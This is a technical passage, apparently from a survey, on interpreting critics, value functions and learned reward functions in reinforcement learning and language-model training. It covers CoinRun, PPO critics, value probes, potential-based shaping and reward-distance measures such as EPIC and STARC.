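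The value function and the policy need not agree at test time, because the agent doesn't use the value estimate to choose its moves. The value function affects the policy only through training updates. Suppose the estimate is 8 just before the wall and 5 just after it. With no reward and a discount factor of 0.999, the one-step advantage of walking through is $0 + 0.999 \times 5 - 8 \approx -3.0$, so further training on such levels would at first make the move less likely. The agent received no such training, and the disagreement remained.

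### What happened to the coin feature

These results also bear on the "coin" feature that Hilton and colleagues had found in their CoinRun agent. In 2021, the moved-coin researchers applied Hilton's tools to the altered levels. In ordinary levels, the attribution maps showed the coin raising the value estimate, but with the coin elsewhere they mostly stopped doing so. Several features also replaced the single coin feature in the list, and their example images showed coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The researchers called this part of the work somewhat inconclusive. They also ran Hilton's published agent in the altered levels. Although its critic had a clearly labelled coin feature, its policy too ignored the coin unless the agent ran into it.

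Hilton agreed about the agent's behaviour but pointed out problems with the feature analysis. The altered levels came from a newer version of CoinRun, without the grey squares in the corner of the frame, so they were less familiar to the agent than the team had realised. The team had also used the altered levels both to select the most important features and to compute their attributions, so a coin feature with weaker attribution might have been present but not selected. Hilton suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the altered ones.

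Even a real drop in attribution could mean either that the early layers respond less to a moved coin or that the later layers give that response less weight. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both. The example images can also mislead, because they show only the most extreme cases. A feature that responds only slightly to coins may still have coins in most of its examples.

The coin and the wall always appear together in ordinary levels, so interpreting a critic requires inputs that show such objects separately. The comparison of 950 images is better evidence on this point than the feature lists because it uses the critic's output directly and doesn't depend on which features the analyst selected or how they were labelled.

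### Why the policy and the critic diverge

In Langosco and colleagues' agents, one convolutional network fed two smaller networks, one for the policy and one for the value function. The shared network can represent coins, walls and other features, and each smaller network learns its own weights for them. The two also learn different tasks, since the policy chooses actions and the value function predicts returns. In CoinRun, moving right is nearly always a good action, wherever the agent is. Predicting the return requires some estimate of how far away the end of the level is, and a wall is a useful cue for that. This plausibly explains why the two proxies differed, though nobody has tested it on these agents.

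*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) uses two levels of the game Ninja to show that a value function can need information that the policy doesn't. The levels open with nearly the same scene, differing only in background colour, and the correct move in both is to go right. A trained agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50, and receives a reward of 10 only at the end. With a discount factor of 0.999, the opening scenes are worth 9.76 and 9.51. Only the background distinguishes the two scenes, so an accurate value function has to associate background colours with level lengths. The policy doesn't need this association and may generalize worse if it comes to depend on it.

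To test this, Raileanu and Fergus trained agents with shared networks on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels did better on new ones but predicted value less accurately. This fits their account, but it doesn't prove that accurate value prediction caused the poor generalization, since 10,000 levels are harder to memorize anyway. They got stronger evidence by separating the networks. They trained the policy network to predict advantages as an extra task, because advantages depend much less on the number of steps remaining. These agents scored 62 per cent higher than ordinary PPO on unseen levels of the 16 Procgen games. A version that predicted values instead of advantages generalized worse. The separate critic still appeared to memorize level lengths, but this no longer harmed the policy.

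Garcin and colleagues also compared how much the features of separate and shared networks reveal about the game's dynamics. Relative to a shared network's features, a separate actor's features at two successive moments carried 23 per cent more information about which action the agent had taken in between, while a separate critic's carried 48 per cent less. The critic's features carried 324 per cent more information for distinguishing successive moments from unrelated ones, and the actor's carried 96 per cent less. Roughly, the critic's features track where an episode is heading, while the actor's track what to do now.

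A policy and its critic can need entirely different information. In an imagined assembly line, an agent accepts or rejects each part, and accepting a defective one ends the episode early. The best policy needs to know only whether the current part is defective. Under that policy, the expected return depends on how many parts are left, so the critic's most compact representation that predicts value perfectly records that number but not whether the part is defective. An agent with only that representation could do no better than reject every part. Garcin and colleagues conclude that a shared representation generally cannot be ideal for both the policy and the critic, especially when its capacity is limited. Real networks keep more than the minimum information, so a policy and critic can share layers without failing this badly.

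### When a critic's flaw reaches the policy

In CoinRun, the critic's value estimates didn't depend on the coin. This correctly suggests that the policy might ignore coins too, because both learned from levels in which the coin never moved. But the estimates peaked at the wall, and anyone who predicted from this that the agent would go to the wall would have been wrong in all 114 cases.

The inference is safest when the flaw comes from something that shaped both networks, such as the reward or the training levels. For example, Naderi and colleagues concluded that the reward caused the Crafter agent's habit of walking into lava, and the critic's low estimates matched that behavior. An error confined to the critic, such as the memorized level lengths, is weaker evidence about the policy.

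Such an error can still slow or destabilize learning. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, study what happens when one critic serves several levels that look alike but have different returns. It learns their average value $\bar{V}$, which is wrong for each of them:

$$A^{\text{shared}} = G - \bar{V}(s) = A^{\text{own}} + \big(V_z(s) - \bar{V}(s)\big)$$

Here $G$ is the return, $V_z$ is the correct value for level $z$, and $A^{\text{own}}$ is the advantage computed from it. In their smallest example, the better of two actions earns 1 in an easy level and 0.2 in a hard one, while the worse action earns 0.9 in the easy level and 0 in the hard one. As the policy comes to prefer the better action, the shared critic's estimate approaches 0.6. The worse action then has an advantage of +0.3 in the easy level, and the better action has an advantage of −0.4 in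 the hard level. These errors cancel in the average update, and in the simple model the policy eventually reaches the same optimum. But training takes individual steps, and each step affects what the agent tries next, so a run of limited length can end with a worse policy.

Liu and colleagues corrected the problem by giving the level's identity to the critic but not the policy. With a separate value output for each level, the average return on unseen CoinRun levels rose from 5.76 to 6.80, and the combined score across all 16 Procgen games rose by 40.8 per cent. In a walking task, performance collapsed on both training and new levels when the policy was also given the level's identity. The critic's errors had held the policy back, but no one could have learned from them what the policy would pursue.

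### Good critics with poor policies

An accurate value function does not guarantee a good policy. In Crafter, the critic valued a ripe plant, which the agent can eat for reward, above an unripe one in 99.31 per cent of test states, but the agent ate a plant in only about a fifth of episodes. It collected a diamond in 35 per cent of episodes, although the critic ranked diamonds very well. All the test states came from moments just before success, and ranking a plant correctly when it is in front of the agent is much easier than growing one and surviving until it ripens. Garcin and colleagues found that some extra training tasks for the critic improved its value predictions but could keep the policy from reaching the optimum, because the tasks biased the experience the agent collected.

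The most direct test comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour without trying anything new. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, first trained a value function and then derived policies from it in different ways. One method copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high advantages:

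$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\alpha(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method favours high-advantage actions. Another method adjusts the policy's actions to increase $Q$ while keeping them close to the recorded ones. On a simulated running task, with the same value-learning method, copying scored 78 and following $Q$ scored 131. Following $Q$ did about as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. Choosing between these methods often mattered more than choosing how to learn the value function.

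Park and colleagues also found that policies often did well in situations like those in the recorded data but failed in new ones they reached when acting on their own. Using the value function to keep adjusting the policy during these test runs improved performance. The value function evidently contained useful information that the policy had not yet learned.

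## What value functions learn when language models are trained

In language-model training, it is easy to state what a value function should predict. With a single undiscounted reward at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a half-written answer $s_t$ is

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \Pr_\pi(R = 1 \mid s_t)$$

This is the probability that the current policy, continuing from that text, will finish correctly.

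### One answer, token by token

Suppose a prompt asks for all real solutions of $x^2 = 9$. The policy always begins "x =", then writes "±" with probability 0.6 and "3" with probability 0.4. After "±" it finishes correctly 95 per cent of the time. After "3" it adds "or −3" a quarter of the time and otherwise stops with a wrong answer. The value after "x =" is therefore $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.67$. If the policy writes "x = 3 or −3", the value falls from 0.67 to 0.25 after "3", then rises to 1 after "or −3".

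| Text so far | Chance of finishing correctly | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.67 | |
| x | 0.67 | 0 |
| x = | 0.67 | 0 |
| x = 3 | 0.25 | −0.42 |
| x = 3 or | 1.00 | +0.75 |
| x = 3 or −3 | 1.00 | 0 |

Each change in value is the true advantage of the token that caused it. The value falls at "3", even though 3 is a solution, because this policy usually stops there. The same text would have a value of 1 for a policy that always went on to give the second solution.

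When PPO subtracts the value before each token from the final reward, "3" gets an advantage of $1 - 0.67 = 0.33$ and "or" gets $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, point out that the difference between neighbouring tokens' advantages, here $0.33 - 0.75 = -0.42$, always equals the change in value from the first token to the second. If a critic wrongly estimated that the value rose at "3", the update would give "3" more credit than "or".

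The critic is trained on final rewards rather than on these probabilities. The target for every prefix of an answer is that answer's final reward, so all the prefixes of a correct answer get a 1. If the same prefix appears many times, minimising the squared error leads to the right average. But a long mathematical solution is almost never repeated word for word, so the critic must generalise from one outcome per text.

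### Checking the estimates

Researchers can measure the true value of a prefix by brute force. They give the unfinished answer back to the policy, sample $K$ continuations, and average the rewards:

$$\hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{(k)}$$

This Monte Carlo estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$. For a prefix with a 50% chance of success ($V = 0.5$), $K = 128$ continuations give a standard error of about 0.044, so the method detects large errors well but is too imprecise to measure the effect of most single tokens.

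A cheaper measure, explained variance, uses only the answers that training has already produced:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}[R - V]}{\text{Var}[R]}$$

Explained variance is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a critic that outputs the same number for every text. It is negative if subtracting the critic's estimates makes the returns more variable. Even a perfect value function usually scores below 1, because individual outcomes are partly chance. Suppose half the prefixes in a batch come from an easy problem and have a 0.9 chance of success, and half come from a hard problem and have a 0.3 chance. Exact estimates would score 0.375. A critic could reach that score from the problem alone, so a high explained variance doesn't show that it can distinguish good steps from bad ones.

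### Why conventional critics track reasoning poorly

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO's value networks with Monte Carlo estimates on reasoning tasks. The networks often misjudged intermediate steps and were barely better than chance at ranking candidate next steps. Replacing the network with the Monte Carlo estimates made each round of training slower, but the policy surpassed the best results of the ordinary methods in fewer updates and less total time.

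Wang and colleagues ran a larger check in 2026 on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. At five points in training, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 64 mathematics problems. The researchers then sampled 128 continuations from each of nine places in every answer, about 5.9 million across the two training methods they compared. They set the usual drift penalty to zero so that the critic and the Monte Carlo averages estimated the same quantity.

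In one answer, the policy correctly worked out a case and then falsely wrote "The only solution is x=0". The chance of success fell by 0.992, but the PPO critic's estimate rose by 0.036. Across all the answers, the critic got the direction of change right 50.34 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 per cent at the last. Sampling noise partly explains this, because the measured direction of a tiny change is nearly random and even a perfect critic would often fail to match it. But in a separate test with a fixed policy, a conventional critic was right only about 51 per cent of the time, even when Wang and colleagues excluded changes no larger than one standard error.

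Their remedy, Tracking-Value PPO, changes how the critic builds its estimate. By Bayes' rule, each token $a_t$ shifts the log-odds of success by a simple amount:

$$\text{logit}\,V(s_{t+1}) - \text{logit}\,V(s_t) = \log\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

In the toy example, the odds of success before "3" are 0.67 to 0.33, or 2.03. The policy writes "3" at that point in 14.9 per cent of its successful answers and 90.9 per cent of its failures. Multiplying 2.03 by the ratio of the first percentage to the second gives odds of 0.33, or a probability of 0.25, as in the table. The new critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum to a probability, whereas a conventional critic estimates the value of each prefix separately.

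With the policy fixed and the same loss function, this raised the accuracy on direction from 50.70 to 52.71 per cent, and from 51.14 to 53.94 per cent on the larger changes. The trained policies improved much more, averaging 45.9 per cent accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.5 per cent for ordinary PPO. Better tracking of direction can hardly account for all of that gain. The new critic's estimates were also closer to the Monte Carlo values overall, and its advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often over most of training. Wang and colleagues caution that the number the critic learns to output for each token, though it looks convenient for interpretation, needn't match the true likelihood ratio.

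### Critics that reason before they score

Shan and colleagues suggest instead that a single pass through a network is too little computation to predict value well. They trained conventional critics with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one frozen policy, using ten random seeds for each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and accuracy varied sharply between seeds. In theory, some value functions are as hard to compute as any problem solvable in polynomial time, and a transformer of fixed depth probably can't compute them in one pass, whatever its size. This worst-case result doesn't show that ordinary mathematics answers are that hard to evaluate. Still, critics that reasoned in writing before giving a rating were more accurate at every size, and their accuracy increased with size.

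In a further test, each critic had to pick the continuation with the highest Monte Carlo value.

| Candidates | Chance | Conventional critic | Critic that reasons in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The conventional critic did better here than the 2024 result suggests, though it was still wrong most of the time with four or more candidates. The reasoning critic also did better on unfamiliar material. Its mean squared error on the GPQA benchmark's science questions was 0.030, about half the conventional critic's 0.058.

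The critic's prompt includes the policy's size and its recent average success rate. Removing these hints raised the trained critic's mean squared error from 0.051 to 0.058, and GPT-5's from 0.129 to 0.164. Even the lowest of these corresponds to a typical error of about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the reasoning critic raised the policy's average benchmark score from 50.39 to 51.90 per cent, with about 2.1 times the compute of standard PPO.

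A critic of this kind also writes out reasons for its ratings. In one example, it rated a correct partial solution at 0.6 and the next step at 0.1, and its text identified the valid solution that the policy had wrongly dismissed. This text is more informative than a number alone, but training rewarded the critic only for accurate ratings in the right format, so the written reasons may not be what determined the rating.

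### A well-fitted critic and a flat reward

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent that carries out long tasks in a Linux terminal, sometimes using more than 300 commands. The reward is the number of automatic checks the agent's work passes, divided by 20, so the value function predicts an expected score instead of a probability.

In an early run, the critic and the policy started training at the same time. The critic's explained variance began at −33.6, meaning the variance of its errors was 34.6 times that of the returns, and stayed negative in 30 of the 58 recorded steps. For the main run, Yang and colleagues first trained the critic on a separate set of tasks, and its explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also used different tasks and rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the critic first. Differences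 between tasks may also have raised the explained variance in the main run. Half the tasks had four checks or fewer and some had about 35, so a critic could predict much of the score by recognising which tasks had many checks.

In experiments on a smaller model, raising the critic's learning rate made its explained variance first turn positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the policy's reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues explain that when hard tasks nearly always return zero, a critic can predict the zeros well without revealing partial progress that the policy could build on.

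### Value information inside the policy

The policy may already contain much of what a critic has to learn. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) fits a linear probe to the policy's hidden states near the end of the prompt and near the end of its reasoning, along with its average entropy, a measure of how undecided it was between possible next tokens. The probe predicts the policy's average reward on the whole prompt, not the value of each prefix. Its target is the average reward of the policy's other answers to the same prompt, which keeps it from simply judging the current answer.

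Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a separate critic as large as the policy, on four models with between 1.5 billion and about 120 billion parameters. The probe was about as accurate as the critic and often more accurate, but the comparison favoured it because the critic's only input was the prompt. They then used the probe to compute baselines in training. The policy generates two answers to each prompt, and the probe computes the baseline for each answer from the hidden states of the other, so that the baseline doesn't bias the update. They keep refitting the probe on recent answers because the hidden states and success rates change as the policy learns.

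The probe's accuracy doesn't show that the policy itself uses the information. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) tried to go further in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They trained a small two-layer probe to predict success from one layer of a language model, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. Their probe predicted almost as well with fewer than 1 per cent of the layer's coordinates, which they named "value neurons". They also found coordinates that predict how much a paragraph raises or lowers the chance of success, and named them "dopamine neurons" after the brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected.

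To test whether value neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent to zero in one layer at a time. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, scored 75.2 per cent on a set of mathematics problems before any were zeroed. The table compares the effect of zeroing value neurons with that of zeroing random coordinates and coordinates chosen by Wanda, a standard method for deciding which parts of a network to prune.

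| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random coordinates zeroed | Wanda's choice zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Zeroing the layer-2 neurons also lowered scores on two other reasoning tests by 40.2 and 16.0 points, while scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points. In a separate experiment, three models each wrote four candidates for every paragraph and kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Their average accuracy was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent when choosing at random.

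These coordinates are clearly important for reasoning, but that doesn't establish that they represent value. Some coordinates in language models have very large activations, and zeroing those could disrupt the computation regardless of what they encode. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may overlap, add that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and call their evidence preliminary. A stronger test than zeroing would be to raise or lower the supposed value signal and check for a specific predicted change, such as the model abandoning a sound approach.

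The predictions are also only modestly accurate before the model starts writing. About 67 per cent of the time, a probe on value neurons ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Ranking questions by length achieved 62 per cent, and was more accurate than the probe on one of the models. By the end of an answer, the probe's accuracy was mostly above 80 per cent.

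### Interpreting a value function that may be wrong

A false estimate in one of these critics isn't good evidence of a wrong goal. The CoinRun critic gave a high value to a wall without a coin because walls had reliably come with reward in training. The PPO critic that missed the false claim about $x = 0$ may have fitted its data badly. Training several critics with different seeds would help distinguish these two causes. An error that appears with only some seeds is probably due to poor fitting, whereas one that recurs across seeds suggests a regularity in the training data or a limit that all the critics share.

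Monte Carlo estimates can also be used to test individual features. A researcher could insert a phrase such as "let me check this" into a partial solution, record how much the critic's estimate changes, and sample new continuations to see whether the policy's chance of success changes too. If only the estimate changes, the critic is responding to a proxy, but if both change, it has correctly learned that the phrase affects this policy's chance of success.

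Even a correct finding about a value function can go out of date, because values depend on the policy. In the toy example, a feature that marks answers likely to stop early would lower the value at first, but would become irrelevant once the policy always added the second solution. A description of what a value function encodes therefore applies only to the checkpoint that was studied.

Very little research examines which features of a text these value functions use. Most work on critics measures their accuracy, and most work on internal features studies the policy. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly combines the two by tracking a critic's estimates through mathematics answers while sparse-autoencoder features steer the language model. But that critic is a small network that helps train a separate policy for choosing which features to amplify, so its estimates don't show what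 a value function learns when it helps train the language model itself.

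## Reading learned reward functions when many of them are equivalent

A reward model scores an answer without reference to any policy, so a correct description of it stays correct while the policy changes. It may also be easier to describe than a policy. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue that as agents become more capable, their behaviour gets harder to follow while their objectives stay about as complex. They quote the example of a passenger in an unfamiliar city who can't predict the driver's next turn but knows the car will end up at the airport. As far as they knew, nobody had yet applied neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions.

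### A reward for not seeing the goal

In the simplest test, an agent moves around an 11-by-11 image and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which is in either the top left or the bottom right corner. A network learned to predict this reward from the images before and after each move, $s$ and $s'$, using the true rewards from an expert's games. This is much easier than learning from human judgements.

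They first computed gradient saliency, the size of the reward's gradient with respect to each pixel, and found that it was far larger for $s'$ than for $s$. Applying the true rule requires both images, because $s$ shows where the goal is and $s'$ shows whether the agent covers it. They guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, giving a reward of 1 whenever no goal is visible in $s'$. This can predict the reward because an agent that reaches the goal hides it from view.

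They tested this guess with hand-made images. When they deleted the goal, the output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached it. When they added a second goal, the output was close to 0 even when the agent reached the first. With many goals, the output was negative. They needed the altered images to confirm the rule, because the saliency map had shown only which image mattered.

The map would also have been a poor guide to behaviour. In a new environment with goals in both corners, the network output about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere. Yet policies trained there on the learned reward did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true one. If the two outputs were 0 and −0.1, for instance, adding 0.1 and multiplying by 10 would restore the true rewards. But the learned reward would fail badly in an environment where touching some object removed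 every goal, because it would lead the agent straight to that object.

For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues made occlusion maps using the blurring method that Greydanus and colleagues had applied to actors and critics. The learned reward for Breakout depended mostly on the ball, and the one for Seaquest, a submarine game, on the displayed score. Seaquest updates its score in the same frame as the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help predict the reward. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the reward model's outputs stayed the same for Breakout but became very noisy for Seaquest. They then trained policies with and without the score on screen.

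| Game | Score on screen | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | No | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Yes | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | No | 934 | 540 |

Removing the score reduced returns from the learned reward by 24 per cent in Seaquest and 37 per cent in Breakout. Judging by the maps, it should have ruined the learned reward for Seaquest and left the one for Breakout intact. Returns from the true reward also fell, by 47 per cent in Seaquest and 28 per cent in Breakout, so part of the damage did not come from the learned rewards.

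Saliency gives equal weight to changes in output that affect the best policy and changes that don't. For example, doubling all rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it completely.

### One task, many reward tables

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward are always harmless. The best policy stays the same if

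$$R'(s,a,s') = \lambda R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s), \qquad \lambda > 0$$

Here $\Phi$, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. Adding its two terms is called potential-based shaping. Over a game of $T$ steps, nearly all of what it adds cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

States that end the game must have a potential of 0, and in an endless task the discount shrinks the first term toward 0. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the policy can't influence. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition to the reward can change the best policy.

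The toy game with the key and the chest has four states: in the room without the key, in the room with it, outside, and chest open. The last two end the game. The table shows the designers' rewards and two shaped versions, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The potentials are listed first for the room without the key, then for the room with it.

| | Designers' reward | Potentials 5 and 20 | Potentials 9 and 10 |
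|---|---|---|---|
| Leave without the key | 2 | −3 | −7 |
| Take the key | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Open the chest | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Leave with the key | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| *Return from leaving at once* | 2 | −3 | −7 |
| *Return from key, then chest* | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| *Return from key, then leaving* | 0 | −5 | −9 |

In the middle column, taking the key gives $0 + 0.9 \times 20 - 5 = 13$, and opening the chest gives $10 - 20 = -10$. Anyone reading that column would conclude that the designers value keys and dislike chests. The last column has no positive rewards, only penalties for mistakes. In all three columns, the best plan is to take the key and open the chest, and it beats the alternatives by the same margins.

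Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in an endless task, but it can in a game that the agent can end. If the designers subtracted 10 from the reward for every move, leaving at once would give a return of −8 and opening the chest would give −10, so the best policy would be to leave at once.

Training data can't always distinguish such rewards either. Even unlimited data may narrow the reward down only to a family, which researchers call partial identifiability. Demonstrations by a perfect expert leave a large family, because they show which actions are best but not by how much. Comparisons between whole games still allow shaping if the potential is the same in every starting state. Comparisons between arbitrary fragments of games rule out this shaping in principle, because a fragment can be a single move.

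For language models, the relevant freedom is simpler. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so when both answers respond to the same prompt, training can't distinguish $r(x,y)$ from

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

for any function $f$ of the prompt alone. A reward model might score a good answer about cooking at 3 and a good answer about tax at 1, but it doesn't follow that the model favours cooking. The shift doesn't affect which answer to a prompt is best. Scale is different. A gap of 1.5 means that judges pick the better answer 82 per cent of the time, and doubling it would raise that to 95 per cent, so the comparisons do fix the scale. It also matters in RLHF, where doubling the scores has the same effect on the best policy as halving the drift penalty.

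*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not require both answers to share a prompt. It argues for comparing answers across prompts because the differences in quality are larger on average, which makes labels more reliable. Such comparisons would also reduce $f$ to a single constant, though judges might struggle to compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as a good recipe and mediocre tax advice.

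### Simplifying a reward before looking at it

One response is to search the equivalent rewards for the one that is easiest to read. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, keep the learned reward fixed and train a second network to supply the potential. Gradient descent adjusts this network to minimize a measure of how hard the shaped reward is to read. One such measure is the average size of the rewards, which favours tables with few entries far from zero. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth curves. The method needs only the reward's outputs, and the result is exactly equivalent to the original, unlike a decision tree fitted to imitate it.

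Jenner and Gleave tested their method on a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal. They added shaping based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers, and in each case the method recovered a reward close to the original. It also worked on a reward for following a diagonal path.

However, the simplest version may not be the one the designers wrote. In the toy game, the designers' rewards have a total size of 12. Potentials of 2 and 2.22 reduce this to 10, with a reward of 7.78 for the chest, a penalty of 2.22 for leaving with the key, and nothing for leaving at once. The simplified table is an accurate guide to the best policy, but it no longer shows that the designers rewarded leaving.

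Rewards learned from data were harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained some on preference comparisons made by artificial judges and others by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. In the grid, both kinds remained hard to read after simplification. In mountain car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the simplified curves were noisy but much clearer than the originals. The improvement was largest when the artificial judges had given credit for progress. Human judges tend to do this too, so a reward learned from people could give high scores to what is only a step towards what they want.

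The leftover noise is probably a real error in the learned reward, because the method recovered clean curves from shaped versions of the true mountain-car reward. Shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so two rewards with the same best policy may still produce different policies in practice.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, compare two rewards numerically instead. Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), takes three steps. The first replaces each reward with a standard form:

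$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If shaping lowers $R(s,a,s')$ by $\Phi(s)$, it lowers the subtracted term $R(s,A,S')$ by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The other terms remove $\Phi(s')$ and any constant. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. This correlation does not depend on the scale of either reward. The third step converts $\rho$ to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

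This distance limits how much a policy can lose by optimizing the wrong reward. If $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and $G_A$ is the return measured by $R_A$, then

$$G_A(\pi_A^*) - G_A(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

The constant $K$ is large when the coverage distribution rarely includes transitions that those policies make. With uniform coverage, it can reach the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a grid of nine squares with five actions, that is 405, and with $\gamma$ at 0.99 the bound is 648,000 times the product of $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ and the distance. The guarantee is therefore very weak unless the distance is almost zero, and the experiments are more useful evidence.

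Gleave and colleagues used several methods to learn rewards for a maze where the agent must go around a wall. They measured each reward's distance from the true one using moves by a random policy, an expert, or a mixture of the two. Then they trained new policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The returns below use the true reward.

| Reward | Distance (random moves) | Distance (expert moves) | Distance (mixture) | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
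|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

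For the four learned rewards, a small distance predicted a good policy even after the wall moved. The AIRL rewards had seemed reasonable during their own training, because the policies trained alongside them returned −5.43 and −5.05. But these rewards were poor guides for new policies, which made different moves.

The researchers designed Mirage to defeat the measure. It matches the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random moves rarely reach that spot and expert moves almost never do, so Mirage scored as closer to the true reward than any learned reward in both tests. A policy trained on it failed badly. The mixture revealed the flaw because expert moves led around the wall and random moves from there could reach the spot.

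Later measures take the environment's rules into account. EPIC's standard form averages over jumps between arbitrary states, many of them impossible, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* proposes a distance (DARD) to address this. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) identifies another equivalence. If an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 for the rooms give every policy the same expected return as rewards of 5 and 5, but EPIC treats them as different.

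One standard form that they propose, the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ under any fixed policy $\pi$, removes both kinds of difference. For a policy that chooses at random in the toy game, all three reward tables give 1.25 for taking the key, −1.25 for leaving without it, 5 for opening the chest and −5 for leaving with the key. STARC then divides these numbers by their overall size and measures the distance $d$ between the results. For any two policies such that $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$,

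$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

where $J_1$ is the expected return under $R_1$ and $U$ is a constant for the environment. Unlike EPIC's bound, this covers partly trained policies, and it expresses the loss as a share of the return that was at stake. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound: if the distance is large, some policy change that looks like an improvement under $R_2$ does real harm under $R_1$. EPIC can't offer this because it is meant to hold in any environment, including ones where actions make no difference.

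Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, STARC distances had a correlation of 0.856 with actual loss, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates are rougher in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the correct distance was 0. The copy still had a smaller estimated distance from the true reward than a reward with a second target, a random reward and the true reward's negative did.

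All these distances need a second reward for comparison, but people usually learn a reward because they can't write down the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by distance, reasoning that a result reached by several methods is more likely to be right. But models trained on the same flawed judgements could agree because they learned the same errors.

### Explaining a reward with alternative behaviour

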